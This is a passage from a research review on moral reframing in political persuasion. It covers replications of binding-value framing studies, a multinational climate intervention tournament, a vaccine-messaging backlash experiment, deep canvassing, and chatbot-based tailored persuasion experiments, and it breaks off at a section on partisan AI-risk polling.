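Participants read about a presidential candidate with a progressive economic platform. He justified it with binding values such as patriotism, family and respect for tradition in one version, and with equality and social justice in the other. The binding version won significantly more support, mainly because conservatives and moderates liked him better. The gain among moderates surprised the researchers, and it matters in elections because moderates are easier to win over than conservatives.

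Jansson and Strimling report that the candidate's binding rhetoric did not reduce his support among liberals, who were his base. This fits their own finding that binding arguments don't persuade liberals but don't clearly put them off either.

The researchers also varied how progressive the platform was, which had small and inconsistent effects. If that holds outside an experiment, progressive candidates would gain more from changing how they justify their policies than from moderating them. The researchers also found that progressive candidates appealed to binding values in presidential debate speeches less than any other candidates did.

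Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024), in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, raise a doubt about what produced the gain. The candidate was a fictional Democrat called Scott Miller, and participants also read a description of his political principles, which matched the values in his appeal. In the binding version, he therefore really believed in tradition and loyalty. Conservatives may have liked him because he seemed sincere, or because he seemed to be partly one of them. A real progressive with a known record and an opponent eager to bring it up would find it harder to seem sincere. Similarly, in the experiment on messages from liberal and conservative nonprofits, the frame apparently needed a credible source.

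All of the candidate experiments measured stated support, which may not carry over into action. *Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours* reports an experiment on refugees in which care and fairness frames increased people's intention to vote for a pro-refugee candidate. The same frames did not change their concern about refugee numbers, their views on refugee policy, or their pro-refugee behavior. Voting intention may be one of the easier responses to change.

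### Will advocates use it?

Feinberg and Willer tested whether people might argue from their own values simply because they have never thought of doing otherwise. They showed the same-sex marriage texts to 171 liberals and the military spending texts to 105 conservatives, then asked which text would be more persuasive to the other side and which one participants would choose to send. Most recognized the reframed text as more persuasive (64% of the liberals and 85% of the conservatives). Of those who did, 20% of the liberals and 6% of the conservatives still would not send it. Overall, about half of the liberals and 80% of the conservatives both recognized the reframed text as more persuasive and would send it.

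Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla ran a preregistered study to find out why people accept or refuse to use moral reframing. They asked 249 American liberals who were concerned about the environment to imagine opening a workshop for conservative neighbors and to choose between two short messages, one using liberal values and the other conservative values. Of the participants, 73% chose the conservative message.

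People who chose the conservative message mostly did so because they thought it would work. Several pointed to what it left out, especially the liberal message's phrase "greedy corporations", which they expected to antagonize the audience. Those who refused the conservative message more often said they wanted to be true to their own beliefs. One wrote that they would "be embarrassed" to use patriotic language to win support. Others refused because they found the message pushy and thought it would put conservatives off.

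Participants in both groups felt better about using the liberal message, but their discomfort with the conservative one was mild. On a five-point scale of feelings such as self-disgust and dishonesty, those who chose the conservative message averaged 1.28 for using it and 1.16 for using the liberal one. Choosing the conservative message didn't require sympathy for the audience. One participant explained the choice by writing that conservatives "most likely applaud the suffering of those they disagree with".

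The 73% probably overestimates how many liberals would use reframing in practice. The task was hypothetical, had no consequences for participants and came with a ready-made message. An activist would have to write the message, put their name to it and perhaps defend it to friends. The study also included only liberals, so it can't confirm that conservatives are more willing.

Some evidence suggests that conservatives reframe more readily than liberals. Völkel and Feinberg asked liberals to write arguments against Trump for conservatives, and conservatives to write arguments against Clinton for liberals. They also examined YouTube videos attacking each candidate. The liberals and the anti-Trump videos relied mostly on harm and fairness and almost never used authority or purity. The conservatives and the anti-Clinton videos relied heavily on loyalty but also made strong use of fairness and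 harm. The researchers call this preliminary. Similarly, in a pilot study of 88 people, Jansson and Strimling found that conservatives used binding and individualizing arguments equally often, whereas liberals favored individualizing ones. If conservatives care about all five moral foundations, they can appeal to fairness as one of their own values.

### Can people learn it?

In *Moral reframing accuracy is enhanced through an educational intervention*, Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025) tested Perspectives, an online course, on American college students. The course has five to eight half-hour modules on topics such as moral foundations and handling disagreement. The Constructive Dialogue Institute created the course and employs two of the three researchers.

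In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned classes to take the course either right away or later, then gave students a six-question quiz. For each question, students chose the argument that would be most effective at persuading a liberal or a conservative on an issue such as police spending or trade agreements. Students who had taken the course got 61% right, compared with 49% for students still waiting, an effect of 0.39 standard deviations. In the second study, the researchers tested 300 students before and after the course, and the average score rose from 3.4 to 4.1 out of six. This study had no comparison group, so some of the gain could come from taking the quiz twice or from a semester of college.

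The first study is the stronger one, but it is less solid than a typical randomized trial. The analysis included only 320 of the 775 students. The researchers also assigned students by class but analyzed them as if each had been assigned individually, which makes the result look more precise than it is.

The bigger problem is that the researchers took the quiz's correct answers from the course itself, so the right argument for a conservative was always about loyalty or purity. A student who had learned the lesson would score well whether or not the lesson is true. According to Jansson and Strimling's results, a care or fairness argument would often have worked on the conservative just as well. Students also only had to recognize a reframed argument instead of writing one, and most people in Feinberg and Willer's study could already recognize one.

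Writing a good reframed argument seems to be hard. Feinberg and Willer took the few reframed arguments that participants had written in their first two studies and showed new readers from the other side either these or the ordinary arguments. The conservatives' reframed arguments for official English persuaded liberals more than the ordinary ones did, but the liberals' reframed arguments for same-sex marriage did no better with conservatives than the ordinary ones. Conservatives had written only seven reframed arguments and liberals eight, so the difference may be due more to those 15 texts than to the two groups.

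## Larger and later tests, including failures and backfire

Most of the favorable results so far come from samples of a few hundred people, and Feinberg, Willer or their collaborators ran many of the studies. Other teams have since retested the environmental experiments, often with preregistered designs, and researchers have used large tournaments to compare binding messages with other ways of persuading people about climate change. The later results are mostly weaker. A patriotic message about COVID-19 vaccines often made Republicans less favorable to vaccination.

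### Retesting the purity text

Two of the closest tests of the 2013 purity experiment had different results. Both were conceptual replications, which test the same hypothesis without copying the original procedure.

*Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?* (Kim, Hammond and Milfont, 2023) used three short messages, one each for loyalty, authority and purity. The loyalty message asked readers to "protect the natural environment as a sign of loyalty to our country". In a pilot study, 96 Americans tried to match each message to one of six descriptions of moral foundations. Between 64% and 70% picked the right description, so most recognized the intended frame.

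In the main study, 705 American adults read one of the three messages or a control message that gave the same practical advice (recycle, consume less, drive less) without the binding language. They then rated how likely they were to do ten things, such as composting or using reusable grocery bags, and said whether they wanted more information about protecting the environment. None of the three messages narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives on either outcome.

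In the control group, each step toward the conservative end of the seven-point ideology scale went with a 0.15-point drop in people's intentions, also measured on a seven-point scale. To close the gap, a message would have had to cancel that drop. The purity message made it slightly steeper, by 0.03 points, with a 95% interval from 0.13 points steeper to 0.08 points flatter. At best, then, the purity message closed about half of the gap, and the authority message about a third. The result for the loyalty message is less conclusive because its interval extends to 0.14 points flatter, which would close nearly the whole gap. In 2013, by contrast, the purity text left no significant gap in general attitudes.

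Kim and colleagues had some of the same problems as the researchers they were checking. About half of their participants were liberal and only 30% were conservative, which leaves around 54 conservatives per message. They also note that the control message mentioned "the places we live in", which some readers may have taken as a mild appeal to loyalty. They dropped 59 people who couldn't recall their message's main point, but that should, if anything, make the messages look more effective.

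The other retest gave the theory more support. *Moral Framing Effects on Environmental Attitudes* (2025) tested care and sanctity messages on 699 Turkish speakers. The sanctity message improved conservatives' environmental attitudes and the care message had no significant effect, much as in the original. But both messages increased donations to an environmental cause, the outcome closest to action. In an exploratory analysis, the sanctity message mainly affected people who scored low or moderate on actively open-minded thinking, the habit of looking for evidence against one's own views.

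### Retesting the patriotic appeal

The patriotic appeal has a worse record. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, ran a preregistered replication of Wolsko's 2016 paper, *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*. In both of their studies, appeals to conservative values failed to close the gap between conservatives and liberals in environmental attitudes or intentions. An unpublished preregistered study by Crawford (2018), which Kim and colleagues cite, also failed to reproduce the key findings of one of Wolsko's experiments.

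Hurst and Stern's study also looks weaker in this light. Their conservative message made conservatives more likely to say they supported the transition away from fossil fuels, but according to Kim and colleagues there was little evidence that it changed what conservatives intended to do or whether they wanted to learn more.

### The 63-country tournament

The largest test of a binding message so far was part of a tournament of climate interventions. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) asked behavioral scientists to propose short interventions, had other experts rate the proposals, and tested the 11 most promising on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each participant received one intervention or, in the control group, read a literary passage.

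One of the 11 was a binding message based on Wolsko's. It combined authority (scientists and military experts agree), purity ("keep our air, water, and land pure") and loyalty (in its American wording, climate action is "the American solution"). Another, based on the early experiment by Feygina and colleagues, presented climate change as a threat to the nation's way of life and climate action as the patriotic response.

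The researchers measured four outcomes: belief in climate change, support for nine climate policies, willingness to share climate information on social media, and participation in a task that funded real tree planting. They paid for one tree for each page of numbers a participant screened, up to eight trees.

Even the most effective interventions had small effects on opinion. The best one for belief, which made climate change feel closer to home, added 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The best one for policy support, writing a letter to a member of a future generation, added 2.6 points. The interventions generally increased sharing, and a text designed to provoke negative emotions increased it by 12 percentage points. None increased tree planting. The binding message was not the most effective intervention on any outcome.

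*The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed data from 51,224 of these participants by ideology. It split each country's sample at the median ideology, so "conservative" means the more conservative half of the people surveyed in that country. The table shows how each half responded to the two relevant messages, compared with the control group.

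| Outcome | Binding message, liberals | Binding message, conservatives | Patriotic message, liberals | Patriotic message, conservatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in climate change | Raised | No significant change | Raised | Raised |
| Support for climate policy | No significant change | No significant change | Raised | No significant change |
| Tree planting | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change | Lowered |

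The binding message, though designed for conservatives, significantly raised belief only among liberals, and the patriotic message raised support for climate policy only among liberals. On belief and policy support, neither message's effect differed significantly between the liberal and conservative halves of the sample, so these results are not good evidence that such messages work better on liberals. But there is no sign of the advantage among conservatives that the theory predicts.

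The sample is large enough to make the null result informative. Each half had roughly 2,100 people per message, which gives a margin of error of about 0.06 standard deviations for a comparison with the control group. The binding message's effect on conservatives was not significant, so the estimate must have been smaller than that margin, and the true effect is very likely below about 0.12 standard deviations, or around 3 points out of 100 on the belief scale.

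The tournament is a less direct test of the American claim, though. The link between conservatism and the binding foundations varies between countries, and fewer than 8,000 of the participants were American. The more conservative half of a sample also includes many moderates, and that half already scored 74 out of 100 on belief in climate change without any message. The final analysis also excluded 36% of the people who completed the study.

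The tree-planting result has a more favorable reading. Participants had limited time, and the longer interventions left less of it for the task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time spent on each intervention, the binding message was one of five that increased planting. But this analysis was exploratory, and the researchers didn't randomize how long people spent. People who read a message carefully are probably also more willing to screen pages of numbers, which would produce the same pattern even if the message had no effect.

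### Patriotism and COVID-19 vaccines

*Republican Pushback on Patriotism-Linked COVID-19 Vaccine Messages* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in a national survey of 3,058 Republicans. Three groups received a message that connected vaccination to patriotism, attributed to a public health official in one group, a Republican voter in another, and a Democratic voter in the third. A control group received no message.

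If the message helped anyone, it helped only Republicans who were already vaccinated and boosted. It had no effect on everyone else or, more often, led them to express less favorable views of vaccination. The backlash was stronger when the message came from a Democrat or a public health official.

This is a backfire in the strict sense, because the comparison group read nothing. It is also more trustworthy than most of the early results, because each version of the message went to about 760 people, more than twice as many as took part in the entire 2013 purity experiment, and every respondent belonged to the political group the message was aimed at.

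The experiment shows that connecting vaccination to a core conservative value wasn't enough to prevent a backlash among Republicans who had turned down the vaccine. It can't show that the patriotic frame caused the backlash, because all three messages used that frame and there was no ordinary vaccine message for comparison. These Republicans may have been tired of any message on the subject, in which case a plain appeal to health would have done just as badly.

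The exception for boosted Republicans fits Day and colleagues' distinction between entrenching and persuading. These Republicans had already been vaccinated, so they could agree with the message without changing their behavior. To someone who had refused the vaccine, the claim that patriots get vaccinated could easily sound like an accusation. Kim and colleagues raise a similar possibility about environmental messages. An appeal to loyalty can be written to praise people who act or to condemn those who don't as traitors, and threatening messages often backfire. A moral frame may therefore be riskier when much of the audience has already made the opposite choice.

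As Hurst and Stern's study would suggest, the Republican voter provoked less backlash than the Democrat. But even a source from the reader's own party did not produce a gain. An anonymous voter is a weak source, so the result does not show whether a Republican politician whom respondents admired could have done better with the same words.

### Guessing the wrong value

All of these experiments rest on the assumption that conservatives, as a group, care most about the binding foundations. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) ran three climate experiments, with 3,455 participants in total, to test what happens when researchers instead ask people what they care about most. Two of the experiments were preregistered and used politically balanced samples that matched the census.

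They had three main findings:

- Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top moral value, care and compassion.
- Climate messages that matched a person's own top value modestly increased outcomes such as concern, policy support and belief that action can help. This happened across the political spectrum.
- Messages based on a wrong guess about someone's top value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

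The paper is a preprint and may change in peer review. If its findings hold, they explain much of the disappointing record above. To take an invented example, suppose 30% of conservatives put a binding value first, and a binding message moves them by 0.10 standard deviations in the intended direction but moves the other 70% by 0.04 in the wrong direction. The average effect on conservatives would be almost zero, even though the message affected both groups.

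The findings are also puzzling under the original theory. If care is the top value of most conservatives, then the matched message for most of them is about care. Environmental campaigners were already sending roughly that message in 2013, and Feinberg and Willer thought it was failing to reach conservatives. One possible explanation is that campaigners' messages about care mostly concerned damage to nature, and conservatives may respond better to a message about harm to people. Another is that the harm text's small deficit against the necktie text was just noise.

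*Green and Good?*, which also measured people's own values, likewise found that a mismatch did harm, but it found no benefit from a match. The disagreement about matching may only reflect sample size. *Green and Good?* assigned between 109 and 124 people to each moral frame, so comparisons between two frames have a margin of error of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The modest gain that Reinero and colleagues report would be hard to detect at that size.

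*Green and Good?* points out that researchers on moral framing, including Luttrell and Trentadue (2023), who studied appeals for wearing masks, have counted a message as backfiring, or a "boomerang," merely because a mismatched frame did worse than a control message. If the control message also argues for masks, a mismatched frame can do worse and still persuade some people. This is a smaller problem for a campaign than the vaccine result, where the message did worse than no message.

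### Why did the effects shrink?

Small samples and selective publication probably explain most of the gap between the early and later results. In the 2015 health care study, the purity text beat the fairness text by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and a difference had to reach about 0.35 to be significant. If the true difference were only 0.1, a study of that size would find a significant result in the right direction about one time in 12, and those results would average about 0.42. The differences that Feinberg and Willer reported in 2015 range from 0.38 to 0.58, close to what we would expect if the true effect were small and only significant results were published.

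However, four such results in a row would require either many unpublished failures or a true effect well above 0.1. Crawford's study is one such failure, but nobody knows how many others there are. The filter also doesn't explain why a preregistered experiment with a nationally representative sample found that binding language helped a progressive candidate. So some of the early effects were probably real, though smaller than reported.

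Part of the shrinkage also comes from a change in comparisons. Many of the early experiments tested a binding text against an individualizing one, which made the binding text look more effective whenever the individualizing one did badly, as the harm text may have done in 2013. Kim and colleagues compared their messages with a plain environmental appeal, and the tournament and the vaccine experiment used control groups that saw no argument. Both kinds of comparison are legitimate, but an advocate who reads that a purity text "works" will usually assume it was compared with a plain appeal or no argument.

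Political polarization explains the vaccine result well but the environmental failures poorly. By the time Republicans could be boosted, they had heard arguments about the vaccines for months and had made a decision about their own bodies. Kim and colleagues, however, asked about habits such as composting and turning off lights, which are much less partisan than a carbon tax. In the tournament's control group, the conservative half planted 5.09 trees on average and the liberal half 5.02. The binding message had no partisan resistance to overcome, and it still didn't increase planting.

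Wrong assumptions about the audience are a better candidate explanation. They can explain why binding messages have so little effect on conservatives on average, and why *Green and Good?* and Reinero and colleagues both found that a mismatch did harm. But they can't restore confidence in the early results. Reinero and colleagues found only a modest effect even when a message was matched to the individual, while the early studies reported effects of around half a point on a five-point scale from messages matched only to ideology.

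A defender of moral reframing could also say that the newer messages were too weak. Kim and colleagues concede that their manipulation may not have been strong enough, since their messages shared most of their wording with the control. The pilot study counts against this, because most readers could tell which foundation each message was about. But readers can notice that a message mentions purity without feeling disgust, and Feinberg and Willer thought their own text worked by making readers disgusted at pollution.

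Feinberg and Willer have since helped write a much stronger version. It is one of the interventions in Goldwert and Vlasceanu's *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions*, a later American tournament that measured climate advocacy. Participants read about the "pure beauty" of America's landscapes and wrote two sentences on how much they wanted them to stay pristine. They then saw the polluted air of the Great Smoky Mountains, burning trees in Sequoia National Park and the prospect of Old Faithful drying up. After that, they rated their disgust, considered how sinful it would be to lose these places, and wrote about how Americans were failing to protect them.

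An intervention like this addresses the complaint about weak messages, but it tests something different. Participants do much of the persuading themselves, by writing and by being asked to report disgust. An advocate could learn from the results how well a guided exercise of several minutes works, but much less about the effect of an opinion piece or an advertisement.

### How large an effect is plausible?

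When an issue is already polarized, the best estimate for the effect of a short binding message on conservatives in general, compared with no message, is between zero and 0.1 standard deviations, or at most about 5 percentage points. The upper limit comes mainly from the tournament, whose data make an effect on conservatives much above 0.1 unlikely and whose most effective interventions moved belief and policy support by only about that much. The purity and patriotism retests in the United States are consistent with zero. The Turkish study is the main evidence for a gain in environmental attitudes and deserves some weight, but attitudes are the easiest of these outcomes to change.

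On an issue like vaccines, a reframed message could plausibly backfire. The risk seems highest when the audience distrusts the source and many of them have already refused to take the recommended action.

A larger effect is believable in two situations. The first is when a well-chosen frame is compared with a badly chosen one. If a mismatch does harm, as both *Green and Good?* and Reinero and colleagues found, an advocate who stops using the wrong frame could gain more than the 0.1 effect suggests. The second is when the audience has no settled opinion on the subject. The progressive candidate who talked about family and country was fictional, so conservatives knew only what the experiment told them. AI risk could be closer to that case than to vaccines, but only until the two camps take sides on it.

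Advocates could also spend their time on approaches other than moral reframing. Goldwert and Vlasceanu cite earlier research in which a video explaining three climate policies raised Americans' support for one of them, a carbon tax with cash transfers to every adult, by 0.33 standard deviations. The video showed how people would get the money back, which many had misunderstood. Support for a policy that a video has just explained is probably easier to move than belief in climate change, so the comparison favors the video. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that correcting a specific misunderstanding can do more than changing the moral vocabulary.

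To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1, an experiment needs about 1,570 conservatives for each message and the same number in the control group. Of the experiments in this section, only the 63-country tournament was that large.

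## Messages matched to the individual, by canvassers and chatbots

If binding messages have little effect on conservatives because party is a poor guide to what a person values, an advocate could learn each person's values before choosing an argument. A canvasser can do this by listening to people at the door, and a chatbot can use a questionnaire. Both take more effort than sending everyone the same text, so the useful comparison is with one good general message rather than with no message.

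### Listening at the door

For *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* (2022), Kalla, Levine and Broockman ran a preregistered field experiment with Planned Parenthood of Northern New England, a reproductive health organization that campaigns for abortion rights. According to KFF Health News, the organization started deep canvassing in Maine in 2015. In deep canvassing, a canvasser has a long conversation with a voter, listens without judging and tells a personal story.

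The experiment involved 52 canvassers and 1,034 voters, whom the researchers randomly assigned to a treatment or a control group. In the treatment group, canvassers listened for the moral values a voter expressed and then argued from those values. If a voter kept returning to the importance of family, for instance, the canvasser would make a case about family. The conversations had large effects on voters' interest in taking action, and there was some evidence that they changed attitudes toward abortion policy. An earlier study of long conversations about abortion had found no effect on attitudes.

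That contrast is the best reason to think the tailoring mattered, but the two studies may have differed in many other ways. Canvassing can also work without any moral tailoring. Kalla and Broockman (2020), in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, had 230 canvassers talk to 6,869 voters in seven places about unauthorized immigrants and transgender people. Exchanging stories without judgment durably reduced prejudice. Kalla told KFF Health News that the crucial elements are listening without judgment and sharing one's own story. Neither requires matching the argument to the voter's values. To isolate the effect of tailoring, researchers would need a third group of voters who had the same kind of conversation but heard a fixed argument.

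Canvassing also takes a lot of work for a modest effect on opinion. In *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) pooled six canvassing experiments, including the one on abortion, and estimated an average effect of about 0.10 standard deviations. That is the most a short binding message could plausibly achieve among conservatives, but canvassing has the advantage that its effect is well established.

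Their main question was whether it helps to match the canvasser to the voter. In a small survey of academics and campaign staff, 80% expected a canvasser of the voter's own race to be more persuasive. The estimated gain from matching race was 0.007 standard deviations, and the 95% interval ruled out gains above about 0.06. Matching age or gender made no meaningful difference either. This seems at odds with Hurst and Stern's finding that a conservative source mattered a great deal. But a political label tells readers the speaker's political side, while race and age mostly don't. People in a real conversation may also pay more attention to what the other person is saying.

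### A chatbot with a questionnaire

Chatbots remove most of the cost of a tailored conversation. In November 2024, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment on transgender rights, reported in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (2026). They randomly assigned 2,877 American adults to either a conversation of about six exchanges with OpenAI's GPT-4o or no conversation. Everyone first answered the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*. The researchers instructed the model to follow the steps of deep canvassing and to argue from each participant's strongest foundations. In one of their examples, the chatbot tells a person who wouldn't hire a transgender employee and believes in "traditional values and natural roles" that many cultures have given people who don't fit either gender special roles as healers or spiritual guides.

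The table gives the chatbot's estimated effects compared with no conversation, adjusted for differences between the groups and for people who dropped out.

| Outcome | Right after | One week later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth toward transgender people (0 to 100) | +3.9 | +1.7 |
| Willingness to act, e.g. sign a petition (standard deviations) | +0.23 | +0.04 |
| Agreement with statements on rights (standard deviations) | +0.09 | +0.09 |

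All three effects were significant right after the conversation, but none was a week later. Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the gains faded, which is the natural reading for warmth and willingness to act. But the estimated effect on agreement didn't shrink. It lost significance because only 1,155 people answered the second survey. The effect on agreement may have lasted, but the study is too small to show whether it did.

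Uneven dropout may also have inflated the immediate effects. About 12% of the chatbot group dropped out, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If people hostile to transgender rights were the most likely to quit when the chatbot raised the subject, those who remained would look more supportive even if nobody had changed their mind. Under the worst-case assumption about who left, only the effect on willingness to act stays above zero. Politeness could most easily have inflated that effect, because the researchers had told the model to suggest, toward the end of the conversation, that participants take action.

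Crabtree and colleagues had no group whose chatbot made a general argument, so the experiment can't show what the matching added. They looked for indirect evidence in the transcripts by having a second model, from Google, rate how heavily each conversation drew on each moral foundation. A third model gave nearly identical ratings.

GPT-4o did little matching. In roughly nine out of ten conversations, it relied on fairness more than on any other foundation. It adjusted slightly to what people valued. For example, the share of loyalty arguments was about 6 percentage points higher for participants with the highest possible loyalty score than for those with the lowest. But only 36% of the conversations centered on the participant's top two foundations, and 16% featured neither.

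People whose conversations matched their values warmed more at first. Full overlap in the top two foundations, compared with none, was associated with an extra 4.8 points of warmth right after the conversation, but with no reliable difference a week later. However, the researchers didn't randomize how good the match was. The chatbot nearly always argued from fairness and care, so a good match mostly meant that the participant valued fairness and care, and such people may be easier to win over on transgender rights anyway. The researchers adjusted for those scores and for ideology, which helps, but the chatbot also responded to what people said, so receptive participants could have drawn better-matched arguments out of it.

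In another exploratory analysis, however, agreement rose less among participants who scored high on purity, loyalty or authority, the people for whom moral reframing is supposed to make the most difference. The model may have mostly given them fairness arguments, or they may be harder to persuade on this issue whatever the argument.

### Tailored against general messages

Two other teams included the missing comparison. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two preregistered experiments in May 2024, one on immigration (1,862 Americans) and one on how schools handle controversial political topics (1,819). GPT-4 always argued against the participant's existing opinion, in one of four ways:

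- a single general message
- a single message tailored to the person's demographics, religion, party and ideology
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model asked questions and helped people find their own reasons to change their minds, without giving new arguments

The control group read or chatted about board games. The researchers expected persuasion to increase down the list, but it didn't. The first three approaches had similar effects, and overall the messages moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The motivational interview was generally the weakest and had no significant effect on immigration attitudes. It is the closest of the four to the listening part of deep canvassing, so listening without arguing may not be enough to persuade people, at least when a chatbot does it.

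The experiments could reliably detect a difference of about 2 points between approaches, so they rule out a large advantage from this kind of tailoring. But the researchers could easily have missed a 1-point gain on an effect of 3 points, which would be worthwhile for a campaign.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested mismatched messages as well as matched ones in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Microtargeting means choosing political messages for narrow groups or individuals using data about them. GPT-4 wrote 200-word arguments on four issues for 8,587 Americans. Some participants read a general argument, some read one tailored to their own characteristics, and others read a mismatched one, tailored to characteristics they didn't have. The control group read nothing. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message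 added to support for the position it argued for.

| Issue | General | Tailored correctly | Tailored wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On China and NATO, the general message did significantly better than the correctly tailored one. The differences on the other two issues, and the average difference, could be due to chance. Tailoring messages to more characteristics (up to nine) didn't make them more persuasive.

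A study that compares only tailored messages can make tailoring look better than it is. In the NATO row, the general message beat both tailored versions. If the researchers had compared only those two versions, they would have found that a match beats a mismatch by nearly 5 points, and might have advised campaigns to tailor their messages. The early moral reframing studies without a control group have the same limitation.

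Wrongly tailored messages had, on average, half the effect of the general message. They didn't backfire, unlike the messages Reinero and colleagues tested that appealed to wrongly guessed values, but they are another sign that a wrong guess can make a message less persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that even correct tailoring may have hurt because the model wrote for a stereotype. A message aimed at the typical Democrat, for example, could put off the many who aren't typical.

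In a later and larger chatbot study, published in Science in 2025, Hackenburg and others reported that personalization added little persuasiveness compared with how developers trained the model and how users prompted it. They linked the models' persuasiveness to the number of factual claims in their messages. An advocate with limited time would therefore do better to strengthen the evidence in a message than to write versions for different readers.

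None of these studies is a clean test of moral reframing, though. GPT-4 received people's demographics and politics but not their moral values. In the study by Argyle and colleagues, the tailored messages made largely the same arguments as the general ones. When the researchers condensed each participant's text to a one-sentence summary of its core argument, the summaries from the different approaches overlapped strongly. The researchers intended this, to keep the quality of the arguments constant. But moral reframing changes the argument itself, not just its wording. The transgender rights experiment has a similar problem, because GPT-4o tended to fall back on fairness.

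### When does targeting pay?

Some researchers have found that targeting works. Unlike the chatbot studies, *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested messages on people beforehand and used machine learning to pick those that worked better on particular groups. Hackenburg and Margetts, who call this the most extensive evaluation before their own, report that targeted messages had a significant advantage over other strategies, but that the advantage depended on the issue.

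According to MIT Sloan, Tappin and colleagues found that targeting on one characteristic worked as well as targeting on several, such as ideology, age and moral values together. This is useful to campaigns, which usually know a voter's likely party but not their moral values. The finding is consistent with the evidence that guessing values from party is risky, because Tappin and colleagues picked messages by how they had performed in tests, while researchers on moral reframing usually pick them by theory. A campaign that picks messages by testing would send conservatives a purity message only if it had done better with them than the alternatives, and on some issues the same message would do best in every group.

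Advertisements matched to personality have done somewhat better than matched policy arguments. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found a small but consistent gain across four studies. They estimated by simulation that going from an average mismatch to no mismatch would lead about 2,500 more of every 100,000 viewers to rate an ad above the midpoint of a five-point persuasiveness scale. Such a rating doesn't show that viewers changed their minds or their votes. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, also found that targeted ads were more persuasive, even after a popup warned people about the targeting.

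### A good argument or a good match?

A moral frame can work for two reasons that most studies don't separate. It may match the audience's values, or it may be a good argument that would persuade anyone. If the second reason is right, the 2013 purity text worked on conservatives because dirty water and contaminated bodies are a compelling reason to care about pollution, and liberals would have responded too if they hadn't already agreed.

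The chatbot studies mostly favor the second reason, though they didn't tailor messages to moral values. Earlier research that Hackenburg and Margetts cite also favors it, showing that persuasive political messages tend to move different groups of people in broadly similar ways. If this is correct, moral reframing could still be useful advice. Advocates tend to repeat their own side's arguments, and thinking about the other side's values may lead them to a better argument, which they could then use on everyone.

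To separate the two, researchers need to show every frame to every camp. The invented figures below show each frame's effect in standard deviations, compared with no message.

| Group | Binding text | Individualizing text | Binding text's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservatives | +0.10 | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| Progressives, if the binding text is just a better argument | +0.10 | +0.03 | +0.07 |
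| Progressives, if only the match matters | +0.03 | +0.10 | −0.07 |

A study of conservatives alone gives the same result whether the binding text is a better argument for everyone or only its match with the audience matters. In a study of both camps, the effect of the match is the binding text's advantage among conservatives minus its advantage among progressives. This is 0 if the text is just a better argument and 0.14 if only the match matters. The average of the two advantages measures how much better the text is as an argument for people in general, which is 0.07 in the first case and 0 in the second.

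Feinberg and Willer gave all their texts to both liberals and conservatives, but their experiments fall short of this test. They used one text per frame, and researchers need several, preferably by different writers. Liberals also already agreed with most of the positions, and the test needs a position on which both camps could still be persuaded. Finally, the experiments didn't include a general message written to be as persuasive as possible without regard to any camp's values, so a campaign can't learn from them whether to use frames at all.

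Jansson and Strimling's experiment on nine issues is probably the closest thing so far. The same subtraction gives a match effect of about 10 points on their 200-point scale, though the experiment was small and the figure is rough. But the individualizing arguments did about 6 points better on average, and a campaign that had to choose one message would have lost nothing by using the individualizing one for everybody.

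A better test would need about 3,100 people for each combination of camp and frame, or over 12,500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a match effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Asking for people's opinions both before and after the message, as Argyle and colleagues did, could reduce that number. If the two answers correlate at 0.8, about 1,130 people per combination would be enough. Adding a general message and a control group for each camp would bring the total to about 9,000 people, only slightly more than Hackenburg and Margetts recruited.

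## What polls show about Republicans, Democrats and AI

An advocate choosing a frame for AI risk needs to know how far apart Republicans and Democrats already are. Polls can show that because they record what people think before the advocate has tried to persuade them, but they can't show how a message changes those views. If 83% of Republicans want an off switch for the most powerful AI systems, a message about off switches can't add much support for one, and it might still do nothing to change their minds about a treaty or a pause.

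### Figures by party

The most recent polls come from sponsors with different methods and interests. The nonpartisan Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed American adults in September 2026. Labow (2026) presented the results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, and the Los Angeles Times broke some of them down by party in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. That same month, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico, and The Blaze, a conservative outlet, reported the figures for each side in *Poll* (2026).

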